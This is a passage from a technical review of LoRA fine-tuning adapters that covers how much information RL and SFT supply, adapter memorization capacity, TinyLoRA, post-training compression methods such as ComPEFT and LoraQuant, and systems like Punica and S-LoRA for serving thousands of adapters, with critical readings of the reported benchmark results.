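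The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which at one bit per answer gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten for every bit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million answers, or about 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, but did not try this.

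SFT supplies far more information because the model must learn to predict every token of an example. Language models typically have a loss of around one bit per token, so a 1,000-token example contains up to about 1,000 bits. Memorizing the text would require storing all of that information, but learning the skill behind it could require much less, and how much less is an open question.

The one-bit limit applies to RL that gives each answer a single score at the end. Other RL methods could learn more, for instance by training the model to predict how its environment responds.

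### Measuring capacity with random text

Comparing bits with parameters also requires knowing how many bits a parameter can hold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on random text. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memorizing it.

Each sequence in their experiment had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. If the trained model needs only 200 bits to encode a sequence, it has stored the other 504. The researchers added sequences until the total stored stopped growing, then divided that total by the number of trained parameters.

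These are the results for a small base model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps.

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
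| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

A LoRA parameter thus stores less information than a parameter in full fine-tuning, and the difference is largest for rank-1 and attention-only adapters. A feed-forward adapter stored 1.5 times as much information as an attention adapter of the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a larger model, it stored more than four times as much, although the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate. These results are consistent with the poor performance of attention-only LoRAs in supervised fine-tuning.

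An adapter's capacity grows slightly faster than its parameter count as the rank rises. Between ranks 1 and 16, doubling the rank multiplied the stored information by about 2.2.

Tan and colleagues found that the same LoRA could store more on an untrained model with random weights than on a pretrained one. At first, the LoRA on the untrained model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because that model could not make confident predictions. The figure rose to 3.23 when they let training adjust a single number that scaled the model's outputs.

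All these figures are lower bounds, because the amount the adapters stored was still rising slightly with longer training. The largest base model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, and its rank-1 adapter reached 2.0 bits per parameter after a much shorter run.

At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 LoRA on a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 MB. The 2024 results only partly fit the capacity explanation. The 20 billion tokens of code contain up to 20 billion bits, about sixteen times what a rank-256 LoRA could hold, and that LoRA did fall short of full fine-tuning. The programming questions contain at most 73 million bits, which should just fit at rank 16 and easily fit at rank 64, but both of those LoRAs also fell well short. Enough capacity to memorize the data therefore doesn't guarantee that an adapter will match full fine-tuning.

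Tan and colleagues also measured how much information ordinary training leaves in an adapter. They taught Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct three-digit addition, once with SFT and once with GRPO, a widely used form of policy-gradient RL. Both adapters reached about the same accuracy, but the SFT adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with 57 for the GRPO adapter. In a separate task, SFT kept most of the secrets they had planted, while GRPO kept none.

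The 57 bits show a limit of the one-bit argument. If the model already often produces a correct answer, rewarding that answer can reinforce all of it. The argument applies best to answers that the model rarely or never produces by itself.

### TinyLoRA and its 13 parameters

If RL provides so little information, even a rank-1 LoRA may be larger than necessary. On Qwen2.5-7B, a rank-1 LoRA has about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), and an ordinary LoRA can't be smaller unless it leaves out some matrices. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA to make adapters smaller still.

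TinyLoRA builds on an earlier method, LoRA-XS, which takes its thin matrices from the base model instead of training them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and contain only the r largest singular values and their singular vectors. They stay fixed, and training changes only R, an r × r matrix. At r = 1, this leaves one trained number per matrix, or 196 in total for Qwen2.5-7B.

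TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Training changes only the weights v₁ to vᵤ, and several of the model's matrices can share them, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single number. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments because higher values made the results worse.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with GRPO, rose from 76% to 91% accuracy with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Each of the three training passes scored four answers to each of 7,500 problems, so the scores could have provided up to 90,000 bits. Nearly all of that information was unnecessary for the improvement.

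SFT did much worse with the same number of parameters, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. They suggest that SFT makes a model imitate everything in an example, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem. RL consistently reinforces only the features that accompany correct answers, and the rest average out.

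This comparison changes two things at once, though. The SFT model learned from text it had not written, while the RL model learned from its own answers.

### How far the result extends

The starting point of 76% may exaggerate the gain. In a second set of experiments, the same paper reports a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model. From that baseline, training 13 parameters adds only about 3 or 4 points instead of 15. A different prompt or scoring method could explain the discrepancy, in which case much of the 15-point gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The 76% could also be a mix-up, since the paper lists 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-weight version.

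The harder benchmarks are better evidence because the untrained model has more room to improve. For these experiments, Morris and colleagues trained on difficult MATH problems and took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from another study. The last column shows the share of the average gain from full fine-tuning that each adapter achieved.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests | Share of the gain |
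|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2% | 77.0% | 16.7% | 54.4% | 95% |
| 7.6 billion (full) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 100% |

Thirteen parameters produced two-thirds of the improvement, and a few hundred produced most of it. Other models needed more parameters: the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 achieved only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning with 16. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialized in mathematics, achieved 29% with 196 parameters and 80% with about 100,000.

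Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. On GSM8K, Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems, so a tiny adjustment is enough to bring out what the model had already learned. Thinking Machines had chosen Llama for its first RL experiments to avoid this complication.

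Morris and colleagues likewise suspect that their adapters change a model's style more than its knowledge, for example by making it write longer solutions. If they are right, a tiny adapter would work for skills the base model nearly has but fail for facts it has never seen.

The original experiments covered only mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended the method to programming, general knowledge and database queries. The researchers first trained a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B with RL. They then trained a TinyLoRA with 3,984 parameters, using the first model to score every token the TinyLoRA model generated. The TinyLoRA kept 84% to 97% of the larger adapter's performance.

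Their method also helps separate the two differences between SFT and RL: how much information the feedback provides, and whether the model learns from its own answers. Feedback on every token provides far more information than one score per answer, yet in mathematics it gave a TinyLoRA 10% higher rewards than direct RL did. A tiny adapter can therefore learn from detailed feedback, and it may matter more that the model learns from its own answers.

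### What the 26 bytes leave out

To use the 13 numbers, a recipient also needs the base model (15.2 GB at 16 bits), the random matrices, the rule for which matrices share which numbers, and the code that puts everything together. The recipient can compute U, Σ and V from the base model instead of downloading them.

The figure of 26 bytes is still correct. It is the amount of data needed to send one more adapter to someone who already has everything else. The sizes of ordinary adapters also leave out the base model, and the random matrices can come from a seed, a starting number from which the same software always generates the same values. With so little data to send, even a label adds noticeably to the total. The base model's name on the Hugging Face Hub, Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, takes 24 bytes.

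Zhu and colleagues calculated adapter size in detail because their mathematical guarantees depend on how few bits they need to describe an adapter. They assumed the recipient already had the base model, the seed, the placement of the adapter and its fixed settings. They then rounded the 3,984 trained numbers to five possible values and compressed the result. Including the list of those values, each adapter took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, or about 430 to 1,000 bytes.

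Two programs that recompute the shared parts could build different models from the same 26 bytes unless they follow the same sign convention. A singular value decomposition remains correct if a column of U and the matching column of V both change sign, but this change can alter UΣRVᵀ.

A TinyLoRA also grows when someone loads it into ordinary software. With r = 2, it is equivalent to a rank-2 LoRA with B = UΣR and A = Vᵀ. For Qwen2.5-7B, that LoRA contains about 5 million numbers and takes up 10 MB at 16 bits. vLLM doesn't support LoRA variants or ranks below 4, so Morris and colleagues merged each update into the base model instead of loading it directly.

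The difference in size between LoRA and TinyLoRA hardly matters to someone who downloads a single adapter, because a rank-1 LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B is only 5 MB at 16 bits and downloads in 0.4 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

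## Compressing a single adapter after training

Turning an ordinary LoRA into a TinyLoRA requires training again, but ComPEFT, which Yadav and colleagues first posted in 2023, compresses the finished file without further training. Its reductions of 8 to 50 times are the main evidence that adapters can shrink much further.

### Keeping the signs and one magnitude

Most entries of a task vector are close to zero. Yadav and colleagues assume that these small changes are largely noise, and that the direction of a large change matters more than its exact size. ComPEFT has four steps:

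1. Subtract the adapter's starting values from its trained values to get the task vector.
2. Keep the signs of the k% of entries with the largest magnitudes, and set all other entries to zero (sparsification). The percentage k is the density.
3. Give every remaining entry the same magnitude, α × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the original task vector. Each entry now has one of three values, so this is ternary quantization.
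4. Try several values of α on validation data and keep the best.

Take a task vector with ten entries:

(0.01, −0.06, −0.02, 0.05, 0.01, −0.01, 0.04, −0.02, 0.01, −0.01)

Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 0.03. At a density of 30%, only −0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 survive. With α = 1, the compressed vector is

(0, −0.03, 0, 0.03, 0, 0, 0.03, 0, 0, 0)

With α = 2, the three entries would be −0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. Their average magnitude was originally 0.05, so α = 1 weakens them and α = 2 strengthens them. ComPEFT picks α by how well the model performs, not by how closely the result matches the original adapter, so the compressed adapter can have a weaker or stronger effect than the original.

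Multiplying by the standard deviation, σ, lets the same few values of α work for different models. σ was about 0.13 for adapters on T0-3B, a 3-billion-weight model, but only 0.005 for those on Llama 2 70B.

Yadav and colleagues searched over both k and α in their experiments, although they describe α as the only setting they tune. They tried all 45 combinations of five densities from 5% to 50% and nine values of α from 0.5 to 10. For the first LLaMA models, the search took from 8 minutes at 7 billion weights to 49 minutes at 65 billion. For models with at least 13 billion weights, they suggest using α = 1 at densities up to 20% instead of searching over α.

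### The missing starting values

To rebuild the adapter, a recipient must add the compressed changes to the starting values. B always starts at zero, but A starts at random values that the recipient cannot know.

The sender can include the random seed so that the recipient can regenerate A's starting values, as long as the recipient's software generates the same numbers from it. Sending the starting values in full would cancel most of the saving. For a square weight matrix, A holds half of the adapter's parameters, so a 16-bit copy of its starting values adds an average of 8 bits per adapter parameter, which leaves the file more than half its original size.

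Yadav and colleagues assume that the starting values are available and don't count them in their file sizes. That is reasonable for someone who trained the adapter and kept the seed. But an adapter on a model hub normally contains only the final B and A, so someone who downloads it can't compute its task vector. They could compress the final values directly, but which values were among the largest k% would then depend on A's random starting values as well as the learned changes.

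### From 16 bits to a third of a bit

How small can the file get? An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on an outcome with probability p, so common outcomes take little space. If k is now a fraction, an entry is zero with probability 1 − k. Assuming that both signs are equally common, it is positive or negative with probability k/2 each. The average number of bits per entry is therefore

H = −(1 − k) log₂(1 − k) − k log₂(k/2)

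At k = 0.05, 95% of the entries are zeros, which take 0.074 bits each and contribute 0.070 bits to the average. The nonzero 5% take log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits each and contribute 0.266 bits. The total is 0.34 bits per parameter, about 1/47 of 16 bits. The shared magnitude adds only 16 bits for the whole adapter.

| Density | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34 | 47 times |
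| 10% | 0.57 | 28 times |
| 20% | 0.92 | 17 times |
| 30% | 1.18 | 14 times |
| 50% | 1.50 | 11 times |

Golomb coding comes close to this limit by recording the gaps between nonzero entries. At a density of 5%, the encoder divides the number of zeros in each gap by 16. It writes the quotient as that many ones followed by a zero, then the remainder in four bits and the sign of the nonzero entry in one bit. A gap of 20 zeros has a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 4, so it is written as 10 0100 plus the sign bit, for a total of seven bits. The average is 6.8 bits per nonzero entry, or 0.34 bits per parameter, which is within 1% of the limit.

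A program has to decode the gaps to find each entry's position, so Golomb coding is better for storage and downloads than for computation. The alternative is to store two bitmasks, one marking the positive entries and the other the negative ones. For the ten-entry example, they are 0001001000 and 0100000000. This always takes 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter is only 8 times smaller than at 16 bits. But a processor can compare 64 entries of two adapters with a couple of instructions, which speeds up measuring their similarity or adding them together.

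Running a model directly on the bitmasks would require specialized graphics-processor code, which Yadav and colleagues leave to future work. The matrix A would also still be dense when the model uses it, because its sparse changes are added to random starting values that are not sparse. Software that rebuilds B and A at 16 bits keeps the full saving in download size but saves no accelerator memory.

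A density of 5% leaves far less information than the two or more bits per parameter that LoRAs stored in the random-text experiments. Compression this strong can work well only if training used a small part of the adapter's capacity.

### File sizes and transfer times

The largest experiment used adapters from the QLoRA paper for LLaMA models of four sizes. Each model had eight adapters, trained on different sets of instructions and responses. ComPEFT made the adapters 16 to 26 times smaller on average.

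The original adapter for the 65-billion-weight model is 3.2 GB in the paper's introduction but 1.49 GB in its results because the two figures use different number formats and units. A rank-64 LoRA on all seven projections of that model has about 800 million parameters, which take up 3.2 GB at 32 bits each. At 16 bits, they take up 1.6 billion bytes, or 1.49 GB in binary units. The text also describes a reduction from 1.5 GB to 110 MB, but 110 MB is the largest of the eight compressed files, which average 58 MB.

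The reported reductions are relative to 16-bit adapters. They would be twice as large relative to 32-bit files, but rounding the weights to 16 bits is enough to get that extra factor of two. The compressed sizes were calculated with the entropy formula, not measured from files on disk.

Yadav and colleagues measured transfer times. For the 65-billion-weight model, compression cut the time to download the adapter from a simulated internet server from 83 seconds to 2.6 seconds, and the time to move it from ordinary memory to a graphics processor from 475 milliseconds to 19. For the 7-billion-weight model, the download fell from 11.2 seconds to 1.2. The recipient saves those ten seconds only once, but a server that constantly swaps adapters saves a smaller amount of time on every swap.

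### Why compressed adapters scored higher

The average MMLU score rose after compression for every model size, although compression usually reduces quality somewhat. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many academic and professional subjects, and each prompt included five worked examples. The table also includes the scores Meta published in 2023 for the original LLaMA models.

| Base model | Untouched model | With original adapters | With compressed adapters | Gain from compression |
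|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35.1 | 37.9 | 38.4 | 0.54 |
| 13B | 46.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 1.06 |
| 33B | 57.8 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 3.44 |
| 65B | 63.4 | 59.3 | 63.5 | 4.16 |

For the two largest models, the original adapters had lowered the score by about four points, and compressing them brought it back almost exactly to the score without an adapter. The 65-billion-weight model scored between 55.3 and 62.7 with the original adapters, but with the compressed ones, seven of the eight scores were within half a point of the untouched model's. Small differences between Meta's test setup and the one used for the adapters could shift these numbers, but not enough to explain this pattern.

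The main effect of compression was therefore to undo damage from fine-tuning. An empty adapter, which leaves the model unchanged, would also have scored 63.4, with an even smaller file. The adapters were meant to teach the model to follow instructions, which MMLU barely measures, so we can't tell from these scores how much of that training survived.

There are exceptions. On the 7-billion-weight model, the adapters improved on the untouched model both before and after compression. On the 33-billion-weight model, the adapter trained on FLAN v2, a large mixture of tasks, lowered the score from 57.8 to 56.7, but its compressed version raised the score to 60.0. Here compression seems to have removed something harmful and kept something useful.

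Compression also lowered some scores, which the averages don't show. In the results table, it helped in 26 of 32 cases, although the text gives 28. On the 13-billion-weight model, one adapter improved by nine points, and the average would have fallen slightly without it.

Yadav and colleagues chose the compression settings using held-out MMLU questions but ran the original adapters at their normal strength. A fairer comparison would also tune the strength of the uncompressed adapters. If a weaker adapter does less damage, reducing the strength alone might produce much of the same gain.

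The ComPEFT paper's comparison with Sparse Ternary Compression (STC) supports this explanation. STC, designed for training across many devices, also keeps only the largest entries and gives them one shared magnitude, but it uses an average magnitude instead of tuning α. On Llama 2 70B, the original adapters averaged 65.8 on MMLU. STC lowered this to 65.2, while ComPEFT raised it to 67.5 with files of the same size. ComPEFT's advantage came from adjusting the adapter's strength. Meta's score for the base model is 68.9, higher than all three.

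For models of 3 and 7 billion weights, STC did much worse than the original adapters, so tuning α matters more at those sizes. For first-generation LLaMA models with at least 13 billion weights, every method at every density matched or beat the original adapters, even one that only deleted small entries. If almost any way of removing part of an adapter helps, test scores probably improve because the model moves back toward the base model.

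The same problem affects a comparison between compressing an adapter and training a smaller one. On Llama 2 70B, a rank-8 adapter took up 197 MB and averaged 63.8, while a compressed rank-64 adapter took up 56 MB and averaged 67.5. The untouched model scored higher than both, even though compression looks much better than training a smaller adapter.

### Tasks that need the adapter

Tests that a base model can't pass by itself are more informative. Yadav and colleagues trained adapters on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Their base models came from T5 and T0, two families of models that had already learned many tasks.

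| Base model | Adapter type | Original | Compressed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | LoRA | 79.2 | 78.1 | 17 times |
| T5-Large | LoRA | 84.5 | 84.6 | 12 times |
| T0-3B | LoRA | 89.5 | 89.5 | 13 times |
| T5-Base | (IA)³ | 81.3 | 80.0 | 25 times |
| T5-Large | (IA)³ | 86.2 | 85.9 | 16 times |
| T0-3B | (IA)³ | 89.3 | 88.4 | 17 times |

These losses are small, but the models' earlier training may have helped. BERT and RoBERTa had no such training and need fine-tuning to do any of the tasks. When their LoRAs were compressed to files about 13 times smaller, the paper's scores fell by an average of 1.0 point for RoBERTa-Base, 2.2 for BERT-Base, 3.0 for RoBERTa-Large and 4.9 for BERT-Large. The adapters kept most of what they had learned, though BERT-Large's loss is not negligible.

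Compression sharply reduced the accuracy of (IA)³ adapters on these models. On BERT-Base, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 34.5% at recognizing paraphrases and from 91.0% to 45.5% at judging sentiment. An (IA)³ adapter multiplies the model's activations, and Yadav and colleagues think different activations need very different multipliers, which a single magnitude can't provide.

ComPEFT can also compress fully fine-tuned models, with mixed results. T5-Base lost an average of 4.7 points. Most of the loss came from QQP, a test of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, where accuracy fell from 91.4% to 70.6%.

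T5-Large's QQP accuracy fell just as far, from 91.9% to 69.6%, although its average across tasks fell by only 0.5 points. The average stayed high because accuracy on WNLI rose from 47% to 76%. The original model did worse than a coin flip on WNLI, so this gain is little evidence that compression preserved the model's skill. Without WNLI, the average loss is 5.4 points. The compressed QQP file is 10.7 times smaller, which corresponds to a density of 50%, the highest in the search. The QQP loss therefore probably comes from the shared magnitude, or too narrow a range of α, rather than from removing too many entries.

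Scores on validation data fell just as sharply in all these cases, so a contributor who tests the compressed file before uploading it would notice the drop and could share the original instead.

Compression also affected how well adapters could be combined. Yadav and colleagues merged the adapters for all seven GLUE tasks into one, using two merging methods, three base models and both adapter types. Compressing the adapters first improved the result in eight of the twelve cases, made no difference in one and worsened it in three. The gain averaged 2.4 points on T0-3B, perhaps because deleting small changes leaves fewer conflicts between adapters. But the best merged LoRA for T0-3B scored 75.8, compared with 89.5 for separate adapters. Compressed adapters also did about as well as the originals in LoraHub, a method that combines adapters for new tasks.

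### Fewer bits for harder tasks

Adapters for mathematics and programming are harder to compress. In *LoraQuant* (2025), Mirzaei, Wen and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRAs on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and evaluated them on two mathematics tests, a programming test and a summarization test.

The method first uses singular value decomposition to split BA into rank-1 pieces. It stores the pieces with the largest singular values at 2 or 3 bits per number and the rest at 1 bit. A short optimization then adjusts the numbers to reduce the rounding error. Because the method starts from the trained product BA, the recipient doesn't need A's starting values.

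The table shows average scores on the four tests. The bit counts include the scales that each group of 128 numbers needs.

| Storage | Bits per parameter | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 36.2 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| LoraQuant, 3 bits and 1 bit | 2.5 to 2.8 | 34.5 | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| LoraQuant, 2 bits and 1 bit | 1.65 to 1.85 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 34.1 |
| Simple rounding to 2 bits | 2.14 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 33.8 |
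| Signs only | 1.13 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 22.6 |

Making the adapters about six times smaller lowered scores by 1.5 to 2.5 points, and making them nine or ten times smaller lowered scores by 4 to 7 points. Keeping only the signs ruined their performance. Even the weakest pieces mattered, because deleting them gave worse results than storing them at 1 bit.

Mirzaei and colleagues did not test ComPEFT, so its tuned magnitude might have done better than their sign-only method. Still, their results provide no evidence that an adapter for mathematics or programming can lose 95% of its entries without harm.

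One bit per parameter can be enough if the adapter is trained for it. In *BQ-LoRA*, Park and Lee (2026) trained LoRAs in which every entry of B and A acts as +1 or −1, with one learned scale for each adapted matrix. The scale starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like its base. During training, each sign is set by a stored 32-bit number and flips when that number crosses a threshold. The final file contains only the signs and scales, which makes it 13 to 16 times smaller than a 16-bit adapter. The method doesn't help with adapters already trained in the ordinary way.

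On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the one-bit adapters averaged 66.7 on six tests, compared with 63.7 for the 16-bit adapters. As with ComPEFT, much of the improvement came from harming the original model less. Without an adapter, the model scored 54.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The 16-bit adapter lowered this to 43.3 and the one-bit adapter to 52.7. The adapters were trained on Alpaca, an early instruction dataset that probably added little to a model Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. On Llama 2 7B, which lacks such tuning, the one-bit adapters averaged slightly less than the 16-bit ones, mainly because they scored nine points lower on a test of truthfulness.

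### Lower ranks for newer models

The strongest evidence on newer models comes from lowering the rank of finished adapters. This method also begins with a singular value decomposition of BA, but keeps only the components with the largest singular values. The result is an ordinary LoRA of lower rank, so existing software can load it without special code, and it takes up less space both in memory and on disk.

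Many public adapters have more rank than they need. Li and Voigt (2026), in *LoRA on a Budget*, examined 96,370 matrices from 200 popular repositories on Hugging Face and measured the energy of each weight change, meaning the sum of its squared singular values. The typical matrix needed only 31% of its rank to keep 90% of the energy. Energy doesn't measure the effect on the model's behaviour, though, so a low-energy component might still matter for a task.

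*LoRAForge* (Li and Voigt, 2026) measured performance with 50 adapters for Qwen3-4B and 35 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also reported the base models' scores, so we can calculate how much of each adapter's benefit remained after compression. This table shows the results of cutting every matrix's rank by the same factor.

| Parameters kept | Qwen3-4B score | Gain kept | Llama 3.1 8B score | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
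| All | 70.2 | 100% | 71.1 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 70.0 | 99% | 71.1 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 69.7 | 98% | 70.7 | 98% |
| 1/8 | 69.1 | 96% | 70.0 | 94% |
| 1/12 | 68.3 | 93% | 68.7 | 87% |
| None (base model) | 43.1 | 0% | 52.2 | 0% |

The adapters added 19 to 27 points to their base models' scores, so a drop back to base performance would have been obvious. Compressing the adapters fourfold lost almost none of that gain, and compressing them twelvefold lost 7% to 13% of it. Allocating the remaining rank unevenly, with more for the matrices where extra rank preserved the most energy, reduced the loss at the smallest size to 3% and 6%.

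An individual adapter can do much worse than the average. *LoRA on a Budget* reports on twelve rank-8 adapters for Mistral 7B, cut to 37% of their total rank by applying the same energy threshold to every matrix. On average, the adapters kept 91% of their gain, but one kept only 8%. At 21% of the total rank, the worst adapter made the model perform below its base. By measuring how each cut changed the model's outputs, Li and Voigt kept 88% of the worst adapter's gain with the same total rank.

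A contributor could also avoid some of this loss by pruning during training. *Train Large, Deploy Compact* (2025) starts with a large adapter and uses gradients to find the parts whose removal increases the training loss least. In its experiments on mathematics, code and language understanding, the smaller adapter kept most of the benefit of starting large.

Adapters on newer models can therefore still be compressed about 12 times with a modest average loss. The evidence for reductions of 26 or 50 times without any loss comes mainly from MMLU scores that an empty adapter could match. Combining a lower rank with fewer bits might produce much smaller files, since a twelvefold and a sixfold reduction multiply to 72. But both methods discard information, and neither *LoRAForge* nor *LoraQuant* tested the combination.

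The typical 168 MB adapter for Llama 3.1 8B would shrink to about 13 MB if stored at 2.5 bits per parameter, or to 7 MB if stored at 16 bits per parameter and cut to a twelfth of its rank. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take about one second or half a second, respectively, instead of 13 seconds.

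## Storing and serving thousands of adapters on one base model

A company that runs adapters for thousands of customers must fit them into limited accelerator memory and answer requests for many of them at once. Smaller files make this easier, but it also depends heavily on how the server combines each adapter with the base model.

### Folded or separate

An adapter folded into the base model adds no work per token, but each folded model takes up a full copy of the weights and serves only one variant. The alternative is to keep the adapter separate and compute, for each input x,

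W′x = Wx + sB(Ax)

All variants can then share one copy of W, with some extra arithmetic for each adapter. If W has d rows and k columns, multiplying x by W takes dk multiplications. Multiplying x by A and the result by B takes r(d + k), which is also the number of parameters in A and B. A rank-16 adapter on all seven projections of Llama 3.1 8B therefore adds 42 million multiplications per token to the 6.98 billion that the projections already need, or 0.6%.

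An accelerator with 80 GB of memory can hold at most four folded copies of this model at 16 bits, with 16 GB left for everything else. The base model and 100 separate adapters take up 24.5 GB.

Sharing W also lets the server process requests for different adapters in one batch. When a model writes text, the accelerator reads the weights from memory for every token, and in a batch, one read serves many requests. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *Punica* that producing one token per request took 11 milliseconds for a single short request and 13 milliseconds for a batch of 32, so the batch produced about 27 times as many tokens per second. If 32 customers each have their own folded model, their requests can't share a batch.

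Hu and colleagues suggested switching variants by subtracting one adapter from the base model and adding another. This needs only one copy of the weights, but Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *S-LoRA* that the server can't run different adapters at the same time.

Folding an adapter into the base model makes sense when the adapter is popular enough to fill its own batches. At the company that Jaiswal and colleagues studied, five of more than a thousand adapters received over 70% of the requests for one model in one region during a week in October 2025. They suggest folding such adapters into models on dedicated servers. Each of the other adapters received less than 1% of the traffic, so a dedicated copy of the model would mostly sit idle.

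### Punica and S-LoRA

Two systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, introduced the main methods that servers still use for separate adapters. Punica processes a mixed batch in four steps:

1. It places requests for the same adapter next to each other.
2. It multiplies all the inputs by W in one operation.
3. It multiplies each group's inputs by that group's A and then its B. A special program for the accelerator handles all groups at once.
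4. It adds the two results.

On Llama 2 7B, Punica produced about 1,044 tokens per second whether the requests used one adapter or many. The baseline systems could batch only requests for the same adapter, so they slowed sharply when every request used a different one.

A new request may need an adapter that is not yet in accelerator memory. Chen and colleagues report that copying a rank-16 adapter from the server's ordinary memory takes about 2 milliseconds, while one step of text generation takes about 30. Punica copies the adapter while other requests continue, and the new request joins the batch at the next step.

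S-LoRA keeps all adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch uses. A server with 256 GB of main memory could hold about 3,000 typical 16-bit adapters for Llama 3.1 8B.

Adapters share accelerator memory with the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results a model keeps for text it has already processed. Both vary in size and stay in memory only briefly, so they can leave gaps too small to use. S-LoRA avoids this by dividing the memory into equal pages, each holding one vector whose length equals the model's hidden size. A cached matrix for 500 tokens takes 500 pages, and a LoRA matrix of rank 16 takes 16. Any free page can hold either kind of data. S-LoRA also loads adapters in advance for requests waiting in the queue.

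Adapters of different ranks can still slow each other down. When Jaiswal and colleagues served a rank-8 adapter alongside a rank-128 one, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token from the rank-8 adapter rose by 84%. They attribute this to the software sizing its work for the highest rank in the batch, so they designed their system to place adapters of similar rank on the same server.

The same experiments show that counting multiplications can badly underestimate the delay. Llama 7B took 2.7 times as long to process a 2,000-token prompt with a rank-128 adapter as with a rank-8 one. By the formula, even the rank-128 adapter adds only about 2% to the model's multiplications, because it changes just the attention matrices. Accelerators probably handle the adapter's thin matrices much less efficiently than large ones.

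Kliukovkin checked what serving software supported in November 2026. vLLM and SGLang can load and remove adapters while running, and both batch requests for different adapters using methods from the 2023 systems. When vLLM runs out of room, it drops the adapter that has gone unused the longest. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, accepts a different adapter with each request but doesn't batch requests for different adapters together.

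An adapter changes the contents of the KV cache, so a server generally can't reuse one adapter's cache for another. To run three adapters on the same long document, the server must process it three times. Nine research systems are designed to avoid this repetition, but eight of them either give approximate results or need specially trained adapters.

### Speed-ups that cannot be compared

Papers on adapter serving report improvements over "vLLM" ranging from a few percent to 57.9 times. In a review of 62 systems, Kliukovkin found that this name referred to at least five different setups.

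| What "vLLM" referred to | Papers |
|---|---|
| vLLM's own support for multiple adapters | 17 |
| Adapters folded into the base model | 6 |
| The base model without adapters | 3 |
| vLLM running beside separate fine-tuning software | 3 |
| A system built on vLLM that swaps whole models | 1 |

Three of the 27 papers used two setups, so the total is 30. Few setups were available for the earliest papers because vLLM did not yet support multiple adapters.

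dLoRA's developers reported the largest speedup, 57.9 times, over folded models. EpiLoRA, a 2026 system, was only 1.05 to 1.09 times as fast as a well-tuned version of vLLM's own adapter support. These numbers don't show that dLoRA is faster than EpiLoRA, because folded models can't share batches and almost any system with a shared base model can beat them by a wide margin.

Similarly, Punica's reported gain of up to 12 times came from batching different adapters, not from processing each request faster. When all requests were for the same model, vLLM running without an adapter was 9% faster than Punica.

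The result also depends on the number of adapters. With 128 adapters, LoRazor, another 2026 system, handled up to 3.02 times as many requests as vLLM, but with four it handled only 1.04 to 1.12 times as many. Among the 47 systems whose papers state the number of adapters in their main test, the median is 20, and only four used 1,000 or more. Twenty typical 16-bit adapters for an 8B model take up 1.7 GB, so they can all stay in accelerator memory. A test of that size may reveal little about a server that constantly has to load adapters.

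Researchers also have to guess how many requests each adapter will receive, because Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that identifies the adapter used. Downloads are a rough guide, since someone may download an adapter once and use it thousands of times. In his census, 1% of the public adapters received 30% of the downloads over 30 days.

Kliukovkin did not run the systems himself, so the review can't tell an operator which one is fastest.

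### Loading delays in a production service

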